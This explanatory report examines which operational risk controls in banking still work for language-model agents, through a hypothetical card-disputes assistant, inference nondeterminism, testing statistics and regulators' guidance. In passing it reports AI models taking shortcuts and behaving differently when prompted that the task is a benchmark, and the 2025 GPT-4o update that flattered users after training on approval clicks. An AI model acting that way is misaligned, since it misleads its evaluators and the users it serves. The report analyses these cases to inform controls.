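# Operational risk controls and learned models: which assumptions fail and which hold

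## What do operational risk controls assume about the components they govern?

Operational risk is the risk that a firm loses money through its own running, as when a clerk pays the wrong account, a system fails overnight or a fraudster gets in. The standard definition comes from the capital rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree common rules for banks. *Definitions and application* (2023) describes the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If a bank refunds the wrong customers and is later fined for it, both the refunds and the fine are operational losses, but any business it loses through damage to its reputation is not.

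A control is a step that prevents, detects or limits an operational loss. The definition of operational loss doesn't depend on what kind of system failed, so it includes losses caused by artificial intelligence. But firms designed their controls for people and conventional software, and each control works only if the component it governs behaves in a certain way.

### Five controls and what they take for granted

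Firms use acceptance testing to decide whether a new system is fit for use. They write down what the system must do, run it on prepared cases, and release it if the results meet the standard. This assumes that test results carry over to later use. For example, a program that calculates interest correctly on the test file in January is expected to do so on customers' accounts in March. US bank supervisors already qualify this assumption for statistical models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use, but monitoring continues afterwards because products, clients and markets change.

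Change management keeps changes to a working system from doing harm. Someone proposes a change, others assess and approve it, and the firm installs it with a way to return to the previous version (a rollback) if it goes wrong. This process assumes that changes are visible events with bounded effects. The Basel Committee's guidelines for banks, *Operational risk* (2026), say that exposure evolves "when a bank initiates change", for instance by launching a product or modifying a system. The guidelines separately ask banks to monitor their outsourcing suppliers, but the change process they describe starts with a decision inside the bank.

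After a failure, firms use root-cause analysis to look for the underlying reason and prevent a recurrence. Investigators collect the records, reconstruct the sequence of events, repeat the fault if they can, and follow it back to a defective step or a missing safeguard. They assume that they can reproduce and trace the failure. The Basel Committee expects banks to understand the causes of an event and the weaknesses in their controls, and to include root-cause analysis of significant losses in their operational risk reports.

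Segregation of duties divides a task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve it. One employee enters a payment and another releases it, so an error or a theft gets through only if both fail. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two employees make mistakes independently. Suppose the first gets one payment in 100 wrong and the second misses one error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, one payment in 2,000 goes out wrong. If both misread the same confusing form in the same way, the rate moves back towards one in 100. The Basel guidelines describe dual control as a process that uses "two or more separate entities (usually persons)". When the entities are people, it has usually been reasonable to assume that separate entities make independent mistakes.

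In incident classification, staff log each failure and sort it by type and severity, which determine who responds, how fast, and whether the firm must notify a regulator. This assumes that an incident is a discrete event of a known type. The event records described in the Basel guidelines have dates of occurrence, discovery and accounting, and a category from the bank's taxonomy, its agreed list of categories.

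Poor categories have hurt finance before. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that the AAA credit rating covered both investment-grade corporate debt and slices of repackaged mortgage securities, which hid a build-up of risk before the 2008 crisis. It also cites the classification of deposits before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 as an example of a weak or outdated taxonomy. Neither case involved AI, but both show that a category can still look orderly after its contents have changed.

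### How a learned model differs from written code

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If it refuses a refund, somebody can open the code and find the line responsible. A learned model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples in its data. None of those numbers is a rule such as "refuse if the claim is more than 120 days old". COSO, a US private-sector body sponsored by five accounting, finance and audit associations, publishes a framework that many companies build their internal controls on. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which covers learned models that produce new text, images or code, makes a similar distinction. It separates traditional automation, which needs explicit programming for every action and decision, from machine learning, which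 finds patterns in data.

Few banks train such a model themselves. Usually, the bank sends text to a vendor's computers, where a language model produces a reply, and pays according to use. The vendor keeps the model and chooses the software and hardware that run it. The bank controls the system prompt (standing instructions in plain language that come before the user's input), the tools it connects, and the permissions it grants. The model, together with its prompts, tools, serving software and permissions, makes up a learned system. A learned system that can take actions through its tools, as well as produce text, is an agent.

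The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies note that buyers of vendor models may not receive the code, data or methodology they would have had for a model built in-house, but hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. COSO adds that any vendor arrangement, even one with software running on the firm's own premises, limits what the firm can see of training data, model updates and their frequency.

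A hypothetical bank receives 200,000 disputed card payments a year, about 550 a day. Customers report that they never bought the item, that the goods did not arrive, or that a shop charged them twice. The bank has built an assistant on a vendor's language model. It reads the customer's message and the payment record, sorts the dispute by type and urgency, and passes most cases to staff with a suggested next step. It can also issue small refunds without staff approval, which makes it an agent. A rule-based program could handle the double charges, where two identical payments a minute apart are strong evidence of the error. The bank wanted a language model because such a program could not interpret a rambling paragraph about a cancelled holiday.

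Four properties of learned models matter for the controls around this assistant.

Nondeterminism means that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. The assistant might refund a disputed charge on one run and refer the same dispute, worded identically, to a member of staff on the next.

Distribution shift occurs when a model's inputs, or their relation to the right answers, change from what the model was trained and tested on. A new type of subscription scam could cause this. In COSO's accounting example, a model booked expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly expense. The ordinary month-end comparison of actual with expected figures, a control much older than generative AI, caught the omission. COSO names no company, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

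Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and nobody predicted from examining the parts or the training task. For example, the assistant might turn out to grant refunds more readily to customers who mention a lawyer. No one at the bank or the vendor asked for that, and reading the system prompt would not reveal it.

An opaque update is a change to the model or its serving software that the vendor makes without telling the firm what changed, and sometimes without telling it that anything changed. COSO warns that models and configurations can change "sometimes without visible notice".

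These properties do not all have the same cause. Opaque updates result from renting a model or conventional online software, so a firm that runs its own copy of a model can largely avoid them. Distribution shift affected credit scoring long before language models existed. Generative AI combines all four properties in one component, which in the bank's case can also spend money.

The table shows which properties threaten which assumptions. "Yes" means the property threatens the assumption directly, and "in part" means it does so indirectly or only in some arrangements.

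| Control | Assumption | Nondeterminism | Distribution shift | Emergent behaviour | Opaque update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance testing | A test result carries over to later use | Yes: a case that passed once may fail on the next run | Yes: live cases stop resembling the test cases | Yes: nobody thought to test for it | Yes: the tested version may no longer be in service |
| Change management | Changes are visible events with bounded effects | In part: ordinary variation can hide a small change | Yes: results move although nobody touched the system | Yes: a small edit can have effects far from its purpose | Yes: the firm sees nothing to approve |
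| Root-cause analysis | Investigators can reproduce a failure and trace it | Yes: a rerun may not repeat the failure | In part: the conditions may have passed | Yes: there is no written rule to trace it to | Yes: the version that failed may be gone |
| Segregation of duties | A checker errs independently of the party it checks | No: chance variation strikes the two separately | Yes: an unfamiliar case can mislead both | Yes: similar models may share the behaviour | In part: one update can alter both, if both use the same vendor's model |
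| Incident classification | An incident is a discrete event of a known type | In part: failures appear as a rate | Yes: a slow decline has no obvious start date | Yes: no existing category may fit | In part: there is a start date, but the firm may not know it |

These marks follow from the definitions alone. They show where a control could fail, but establishing whether it does fail requires evidence. The row on segregation of duties assumes that the checker is a learned model. Using a human reviewer instead removes much of the threat, though perhaps not all of it. That row also contains the only "no", because a second check is a good remedy for an assistant's occasional random errors, as it is unlikely to make a random error on the same case.

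To illustrate the last row, suppose the assistant mishandles one dispute in 200. It then produces 1,000 wrong outcomes a year, or about three a day. No single error looks like an incident. Human clerks also sometimes send a small refund to the wrong customer, and the bank would not call a meeting over one such mistake.

A control may still work when one of its assumptions is in doubt, because some controls depend on the assumption less than their users supposed and others can rely on a weaker one. Each control therefore gets one of three verdicts. A control *holds* when it works unchanged. It *holds if adapted* when it works with different thresholds, evidence or scope, such as more test runs or a more detailed log. It *must be redesigned* when its central assumption is false, because it then needs a different basis.

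### The dispute over existing frameworks

Supervisors and professional bodies have mostly chosen to adapt existing controls, but new US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. Model risk is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on it. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text with Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) prominently states that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

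The exclusion separates systems that a bank would run side by side. Learned models that are neither generative nor agentic stay in scope, so the guidance covers a model that scores card payments for fraud but not the disputes assistant, which may use that same score before it issues a refund. The footnote in SR 26-2 that excludes the assistant also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. Even for the systems the guidance covers, the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River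 Associates, still described that request as planned.

Commentators in the trade press objected less to the exclusion than to the gap it left. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the 2011 guidance suited deterministic statistical models and that forcing it onto language models was slowing careful work. It holds that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. Examiners will still ask how the bank tests and monitors its agents and who challenges them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still address these risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less concerned, saying examiners already have tools they can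 use.

By the autumn, supervisors had begun to fill the gap. In September the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law had until then called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The term therefore covers both the disputes assistant and a fraud score, although in most writing on AI it means a system far more capable than any human.

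On substance, the OCC firmly supports existing practice. Examiners should not treat the technology as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The framework's sixteen components supplement what banks already do about models, technology, compliance and operational risk. Controls could become more intensive as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the small refunds deserve more attention than the sorting, unless the sorting delays an urgent fraud case.

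According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some principles of model risk management instructive for these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to nondeterminism, the rate of change, and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. That list includes two of the four properties almost by name. The summary adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework lists what examiners should consider but does not specify how a bank would show that an adapted control works.

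COSO had taken the same position in February, in more detail. Its guidance applies the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 framework to eight types of use, from extracting data to carrying out multi-step tasks. Under the guidance, firms should treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, put prompts under version control with rollback plans, and separate the power to configure a system from the power to approve its outputs. COSO also suggests checking outputs by comparing those of independent models, which is sound only to the extent that the models are independent. In an aside, COSO writes that because these systems are probabilistic, the definition of a "control failure" may itself need to change from pass or fail towards ranges of tolerable error on several measures. The accounting firm Deloitte draws a similar lesson in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls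 Related to Generative AI*, which describes a move from assurance at a single point in time to continuous monitoring. This move implies a significant limit on acceptance testing, which covers only a single point in time.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) presents the fullest case against relying on existing frameworks. UK rules on operational resilience require a financial firm to identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could bear. Shelby argues that this approach suits outages, where a service is either up or down. In silent degradation, a model's answers become less correct but still arrive on time and in the right format, so a tolerance measured in hours of downtime is never breached. Shelby's example is a credit model that keeps scoring every application while the bank moves into a new customer segment that the model does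 not fit. Nondeterminism makes the problem worse because testing and incident investigation both assume reproducibility. Shelby does not list emergent behaviour as a separate failure mode, though in the table above it threatens every assumption.

Banks have other checks besides outage alarms. The guidance on model risk has them compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which is how a bank would notice that its credit scores had gone wrong. This check works for Shelby's credit model but less well for the disputes assistant, because SR 26-2 excludes generative systems, so the bank decides for itself whether to compare the assistant's decisions with later outcomes. Shelby reads the resilience rules as plainly covering AI systems, and proposes keeping them and extending impact tolerances to wrong answers as well as missing ones. This would also adapt the existing rules, though the change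 would be demanding.

Other critics disagree about what is broken. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues that model complexity and regulatory requirements together have made traditional governance processes ineffective. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for a single agent, holding that model risk management is the appropriate framework, which puts it at odds with SR 26-2. It finds the problem when many agents run on the same underlying model, because one firm's model risk then becomes a shared exposure, which traditional model risk management does not anticipate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies a different gap, which is that governance frameworks assess institutions and their processes. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, therefore shows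 that a firm has a well-structured management system, but not that a particular agent is reliable.

That last point comes closest to the real disagreement. COSO and the OCC describe what a firm should have in place, and the invented bank could have all of it: a signed test report, a change log, a second reviewer and a register of incidents. Shelby objects that such records can look healthy while the service gets worse. Neither side argues from measured results. COSO's cases name no companies, the OCC's components are considerations for examiners, and Shelby's credit model is hypothetical. The wording of a framework can't settle whether the bank can still learn anything from its test report about the assistant in March, because that depends on how the model behaves.

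## Why can the same input give different outputs, and can repeatability be restored?

When the bank's assistant decides the same dispute differently on two runs, there are three possible reasons. The software may have been designed to make some choices at random. The vendor's computers may have added the same numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding. Or the model may have received different material alongside the customer's message, such as a different set of policy documents. The bank has the least control over the rounding, because it happens on the vendor's computers.

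### Random choices and changed context

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). If "refund" scores 2, "refer" scores 1, and no other token comes close, the software draws "refund" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token.

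Outputs can be repeatable even when they depend on random draws, because computers generate the draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a deterministic mode that repeats outputs exactly, even above temperature 0, if the seed stays the same.

A change in context is easier to overlook. Along with the customer's message, the assistant receives a system prompt, a payment record, any earlier messages and perhaps passages that a search tool found in the bank's refund policy. If the search returns the same passages in a different order, the model has a different input, even though the customer typed the same words. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, fixed the order with tie-breaking rules based on each passage's relevance score, section and number. Their evidence that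 this helps is mixed. They blame unstable ordering for earlier failures to repeat outputs, but an appendix reports that changing the order had no effect at temperature 0. The rules are still easy to add, and a bank that logs the full input can at least check whether two cases had the same input.

### How a busy server changes the text

Computers hold most of the numbers inside a model to a fixed count of significant digits, a format called floating point. If there is room for only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change a total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, has an extreme case:

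```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

In the top line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a 21-digit number. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1, so it remains in the result.

A model's scores come from a vast number of such additions, and their order depends on how busy the server is. Running one request at a time would leave most of a graphics chip unused, so servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. Each processor can add up a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but some would sit idle when it is small. The software may then split one sum among several processors and combine the partial totals, which changes the order. The order depends on the batch's size and layout, which the bank can neither see nor control, and not on what the other customers' requests contain.

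Thinking Machines Lab disputes many engineers' explanation that outputs vary because processors finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, every result matched to the last bit. A language model producing text normally has no step that depends on which processor finishes first.

Usually the rounding doesn't affect the text, because one token scores clearly higher than the rest. When two tokens nearly tie, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then chooses a different token, which becomes part of the next step's input, and the two texts diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a server handling six requests a second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it,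 most pairs of texts had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new arithmetic is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the lab's faster version of the new arithmetic.

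Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding changes something a bank would care about. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more useful figures from a test in which two open models answered 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, with nothing else changed. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Accuracy hardly changed, with Qwen getting between 93.7% and 94.0% right at every load.

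If the disputes assistant were as sensitive as Qwen, about 5,000 of its 200,000 decisions a year would depend on how busy the vendor was, while its overall error rate stayed about the same. The true number could be quite different, because disputes, unlike maths problems, often have no single right answer. But it is plausible that individual decisions would vary while the error rate held steady, and this matters for controls.

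### What a bank can switch on, and what it can't

A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can now make its outputs exactly repeatable, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the new mode mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. Their method generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, and returns to the last matching token wherever the two versions differ. It recomputes only the requests that must be repeatable, such as those in an audit or a test run. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the model always processes the same shape. By November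 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the delay per token to 4–17% above normal, with every request repeatable.

Banks should still test their own set-up. The manual page *Batch Invariance* describes the repeatable mode in vLLM, another widely used serving program, as a beta feature. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports tests of the first version of that code on the researchers' own machines, where the outputs of every small model tested still varied. Even when the method works, Xin and colleagues' outputs match only for the same model on the same deployment with the same settings, so a bank that replaces its graphics chips or upgrades its serving software can no longer count on matching its earlier outputs.

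A bank gets much less repeatability from a model it rents than from one it runs itself. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), which OpenAI has since archived, promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that one interface has deprecated the seed and another has no such setting. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the identifier for the server's configuration are unchanged.

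Anthropic has removed the temperature control from some recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists it among the settings that now return an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends using prompts to steer that smaller model. An error alerts developers to the change, but intermediaries can ignore the setting without alerting them. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests sent to that model through OpenRouter can still include a temperature, but it has no effect. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in a software library for building agents. The library treated a temperature of 0 as if the developer had left it blank, so Claude ran at a default near 1. A bank using that library could have recorded "temperature 0" in its test report while its assistant ran at the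 default.

### Are small models a better choice for regulated work?

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, think repeatability can be restored. They tested five models on three tasks: answering questions from the annual reports of three US banks, writing a short client message in a fixed format, and turning a request into a database query. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as consistent only if the text matched exactly. The table shows the results at temperature 0, with model sizes given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

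| Model | Size | Report questions | Client message | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium | over 40 billion | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude from this that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and that GPT-OSS-120B is "non-compliant" however a bank configures it. They attribute the difference to the models' architecture.

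The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Each model comes from a different developer, so size is only one of many differences between them. Llama has almost nine times as many parameters as Granite but matched it on two of the three tasks. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four on IBM's cloud, where load may have differed. The sample is also small. Even when all 16 runs were identical, the true consistency could be as low as 81%, according to the paper's confidence interval.

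Khatchadourian and Franco cite arithmetic that removes the effect of batch size, but they did not try it. Thinking Machines Lab used it to get 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B. The vLLM project now lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models it has validated in its repeatable mode. Small models also vary without the fix. In one LMSYS test, 50 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on standard settings produced 18 different outputs, and deterministic mode cut that to one.

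So repeatability depends much more on how a server runs the model than on the model's size. A bank that rents its model can't change the server, but it may find that a particular small model varies less, and that is worth measuring. Choosing a less accurate model just to get repeatability would be a poor choice, though, because serving software can provide it.

The paper's comparison between tasks seems more reliable. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries every time, while their consistency on report questions fell to between 25% and 88%. Short, tightly structured outputs probably have fewer points where a near-tie can occur. If so, the assistant's choice of dispute category should vary less than its written explanations.

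### Repeatable answers can be wrong

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured "repeatability, not correctness". The maths tests by Xin and colleagues show that repeatable outputs can still be wrong. In SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen3-30B produced identical text at every load and got the same 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong each time.

Repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, so it doesn't guarantee stability under rewording. If one customer writes "I cancelled the hotel in time" and another writes "the hotel knew a week before that I wasn't coming", the assistant might consistently refund one and refer the other. Customers hardly ever send identically worded complaints, so stability under rewording matters more for treating them fairly than exact repeatability does.

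Repeatability can hide how close a decision is. Suppose that in some dispute the model gives "refund" a probability of 51% and "refer" 49%. At temperature 0, with repeatable arithmetic, a tester who runs the case 20 times sees 20 refunds. At temperature 1, the tester would see about ten of each and learn that the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so a slight change of wording could change the decision.

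### Which controls need exact repeatability?

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that regulators demand identical outputs, but the phrases they quote read more like demands for good records. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asks for "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". To show the answer a customer got from the assistant last year, the bank needs the stored output. Running the model again would be a poor substitute, especially if the hardware had changed since then.

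Root-cause analysis gains the most from exact repeatability. An investigator who can replay a bad refund can change one thing at a time, such as a line of the system prompt or a retrieved document, and see when the fault disappears. The replay may also have to recreate the batch, because some faults appear only at certain batch sizes, as one did in Claude in 2025. Repeatability also helps change management, because if the bank edits the system prompt and an output changes, the edit caused it. Comparing outputs this way doesn't work when the serving software changes, since new rounding can alter the text of many answers without making them any worse.

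Acceptance testing can tolerate variation in outputs if the rate of variation is known and the pass mark is also a rate. Incident classification also needs a known rate, so that staff can tell an unusual run of errors from the ordinary number. Exact repeatability can weaken segregation of duties, because if the bank checks the assistant by running the same model again on the same input, the second run will repeat any error in the first. A fixed rule, such as a cap on refunds, works whichever output the model produces.

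To measure how often its decisions vary, the bank could rerun a sample of past disputes at different times of day, since a test on a quiet Sunday might miss the effect of load. It should count changed decisions and ignore changed wording, because in Xin and colleagues' tests the text changed at least 20 times as often as the answer.

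## What can an acceptance test show about a learned model?

Suppose a conventional refund program must refuse any claim made more than 120 days after the payment. A tester enters claims made at 119, 120 and 121 days, one with no date and one dated next year. Testing both 57 and 58 days would add nothing, because the program runs the same line of code for both. The tester's five cases are enough to show how the rule treats almost every claim the bank will receive.

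A test this small is enough only if four things are true. The specification has to be finite, so that the tester can list everything the program must do. The program has to process groups of inputs in the same way, so that one case can represent thousands. Test conditions have to match conditions in use. And parts that work separately have to keep working when the bank combines them.

Ordinary software sometimes breaks each of these conditions. For example, a payment screen and a ledger can both pass their tests even though one treats amounts as dollars and the other as cents. A programmer can usually find such exceptions by reading the code, but nobody can find them that way in the model behind the disputes assistant.

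### Similar disputes, different decisions

The assistant may decide differently when two customers describe the same cancelled hotel booking in different words. A correct decision on one message is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it would be with written code.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, at least for some models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

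This evidence is tentative. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier trials. The line also added information, so it did more than reword the input. Still, it didn't change the task, and two successive versions from one vendor responded very differently. A bank can't tell in advance how sensitive its assistant will be to the way customers write, but it can measure this with little effort by putting the same facts in several wordings and counting how often the decision changes.

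### How many clean tests are enough?

If the tester can't assume that the assistant treats similar cases alike, any conclusion has to rest mainly on sampling. The bank draws disputes at random, runs the assistant on them, counts the errors, and uses that count to estimate the error rate on the disputes it didn't draw.

A test with no errors at all is the simplest case. If the assistant gets a share p of disputes wrong, the chance that n independent tests all come out right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

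```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ -ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

If the error rate were any higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one error. The table applies this to the bank's 200,000 disputes a year.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |

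The true number of errors might be much lower, even zero. But to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, a bank needs about 30,000 tests with no errors. A single error in 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound from 200 errors a year to about 320.

Impressive test results can leave a lot of room for error. The consultancy Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed all 160 jobs in one part of its benchmark, where a job counts only if all of it is right. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.9%, which would mean some 3,800 errors a year in the disputes department.

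The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a tester writes 300 stories and asks a language model for ten versions of each, the bank has 3,000 tests but may learn little more than it would from 300. Running the same dispute ten times shows only how much the assistant's decision varies on that dispute.

An overall rate can also hide a bad result in a small group. Suppose 1% of disputes involve a fraud still in progress, where a day's delay costs the customer more money. A random sample of 3,000 disputes contains about 30 of these. If the assistant handles all 30 correctly, the upper bound for that group is still about 10%, so the bank can't rule out 200 mishandled frauds a year.

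Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. At five minutes a case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they notice only 80% of the wrong decisions, the upper bound on the error rate after a test of n cases with no recorded errors rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

These limits were known long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that establishing the reliability of such software would take an impossibly large amount of testing. The target for the flight-critical parts of an airliner is at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. By the 3/n formula, showing this would take three billion flights without a failure, or more than three million years in the air.

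*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in the same year. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

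Modest reliability may be adequate for small refunds. A bank that can tolerate one wrong refund in 200 can test for that in a week or two. Testers can learn about written code by reading it as well as running it, but with a rented language model they have to rely mostly on the test sample. They can rely on it only if the graders count the right errors and the test resembles real use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

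On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a launch process with several layers of tests.

The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been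 limiting flattery.

OpenAI then tested the combined model in four ways. Offline tests, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, which was a different problem. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the new model. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model informally, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off.

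Those testers had not named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI had good numbers and launched the model despite the testers' vague unease.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

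The most useful part of this case for a bank is that OpenAI's specification covered flattery, but OpenAI did not turn that rule into a launch test. It is hard to list in advance every way a conversation can go wrong, and the launch tests covered only some of them. The bank faces the same difficulty with its assistant. A requirement to treat customers fairly covers the case where customers who mention a lawyer get refunds more easily, but the bank will test for that only if someone thinks of it.

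The A/B test was very realistic, since real users were having their own conversations. But it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model was better. A bank would repeat this mistake if it judged the assistant by customer satisfaction, because an assistant that refunded every customer would probably score very well.

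The evidence that the combination of changes caused the flattery is weaker. OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release, called it an early assessment, and said only that each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The programmer Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. That seems right about this launch. It's harder to say how much weight expert testers deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers were uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine.

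OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules to give testers' judgement more weight. It can now block a launch on judgement alone because of behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results are good. It also added tests for flattery and planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers before some launches. OpenAI had told users little about this update because it expected the effects to be small, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

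### Benchmark scores and real work

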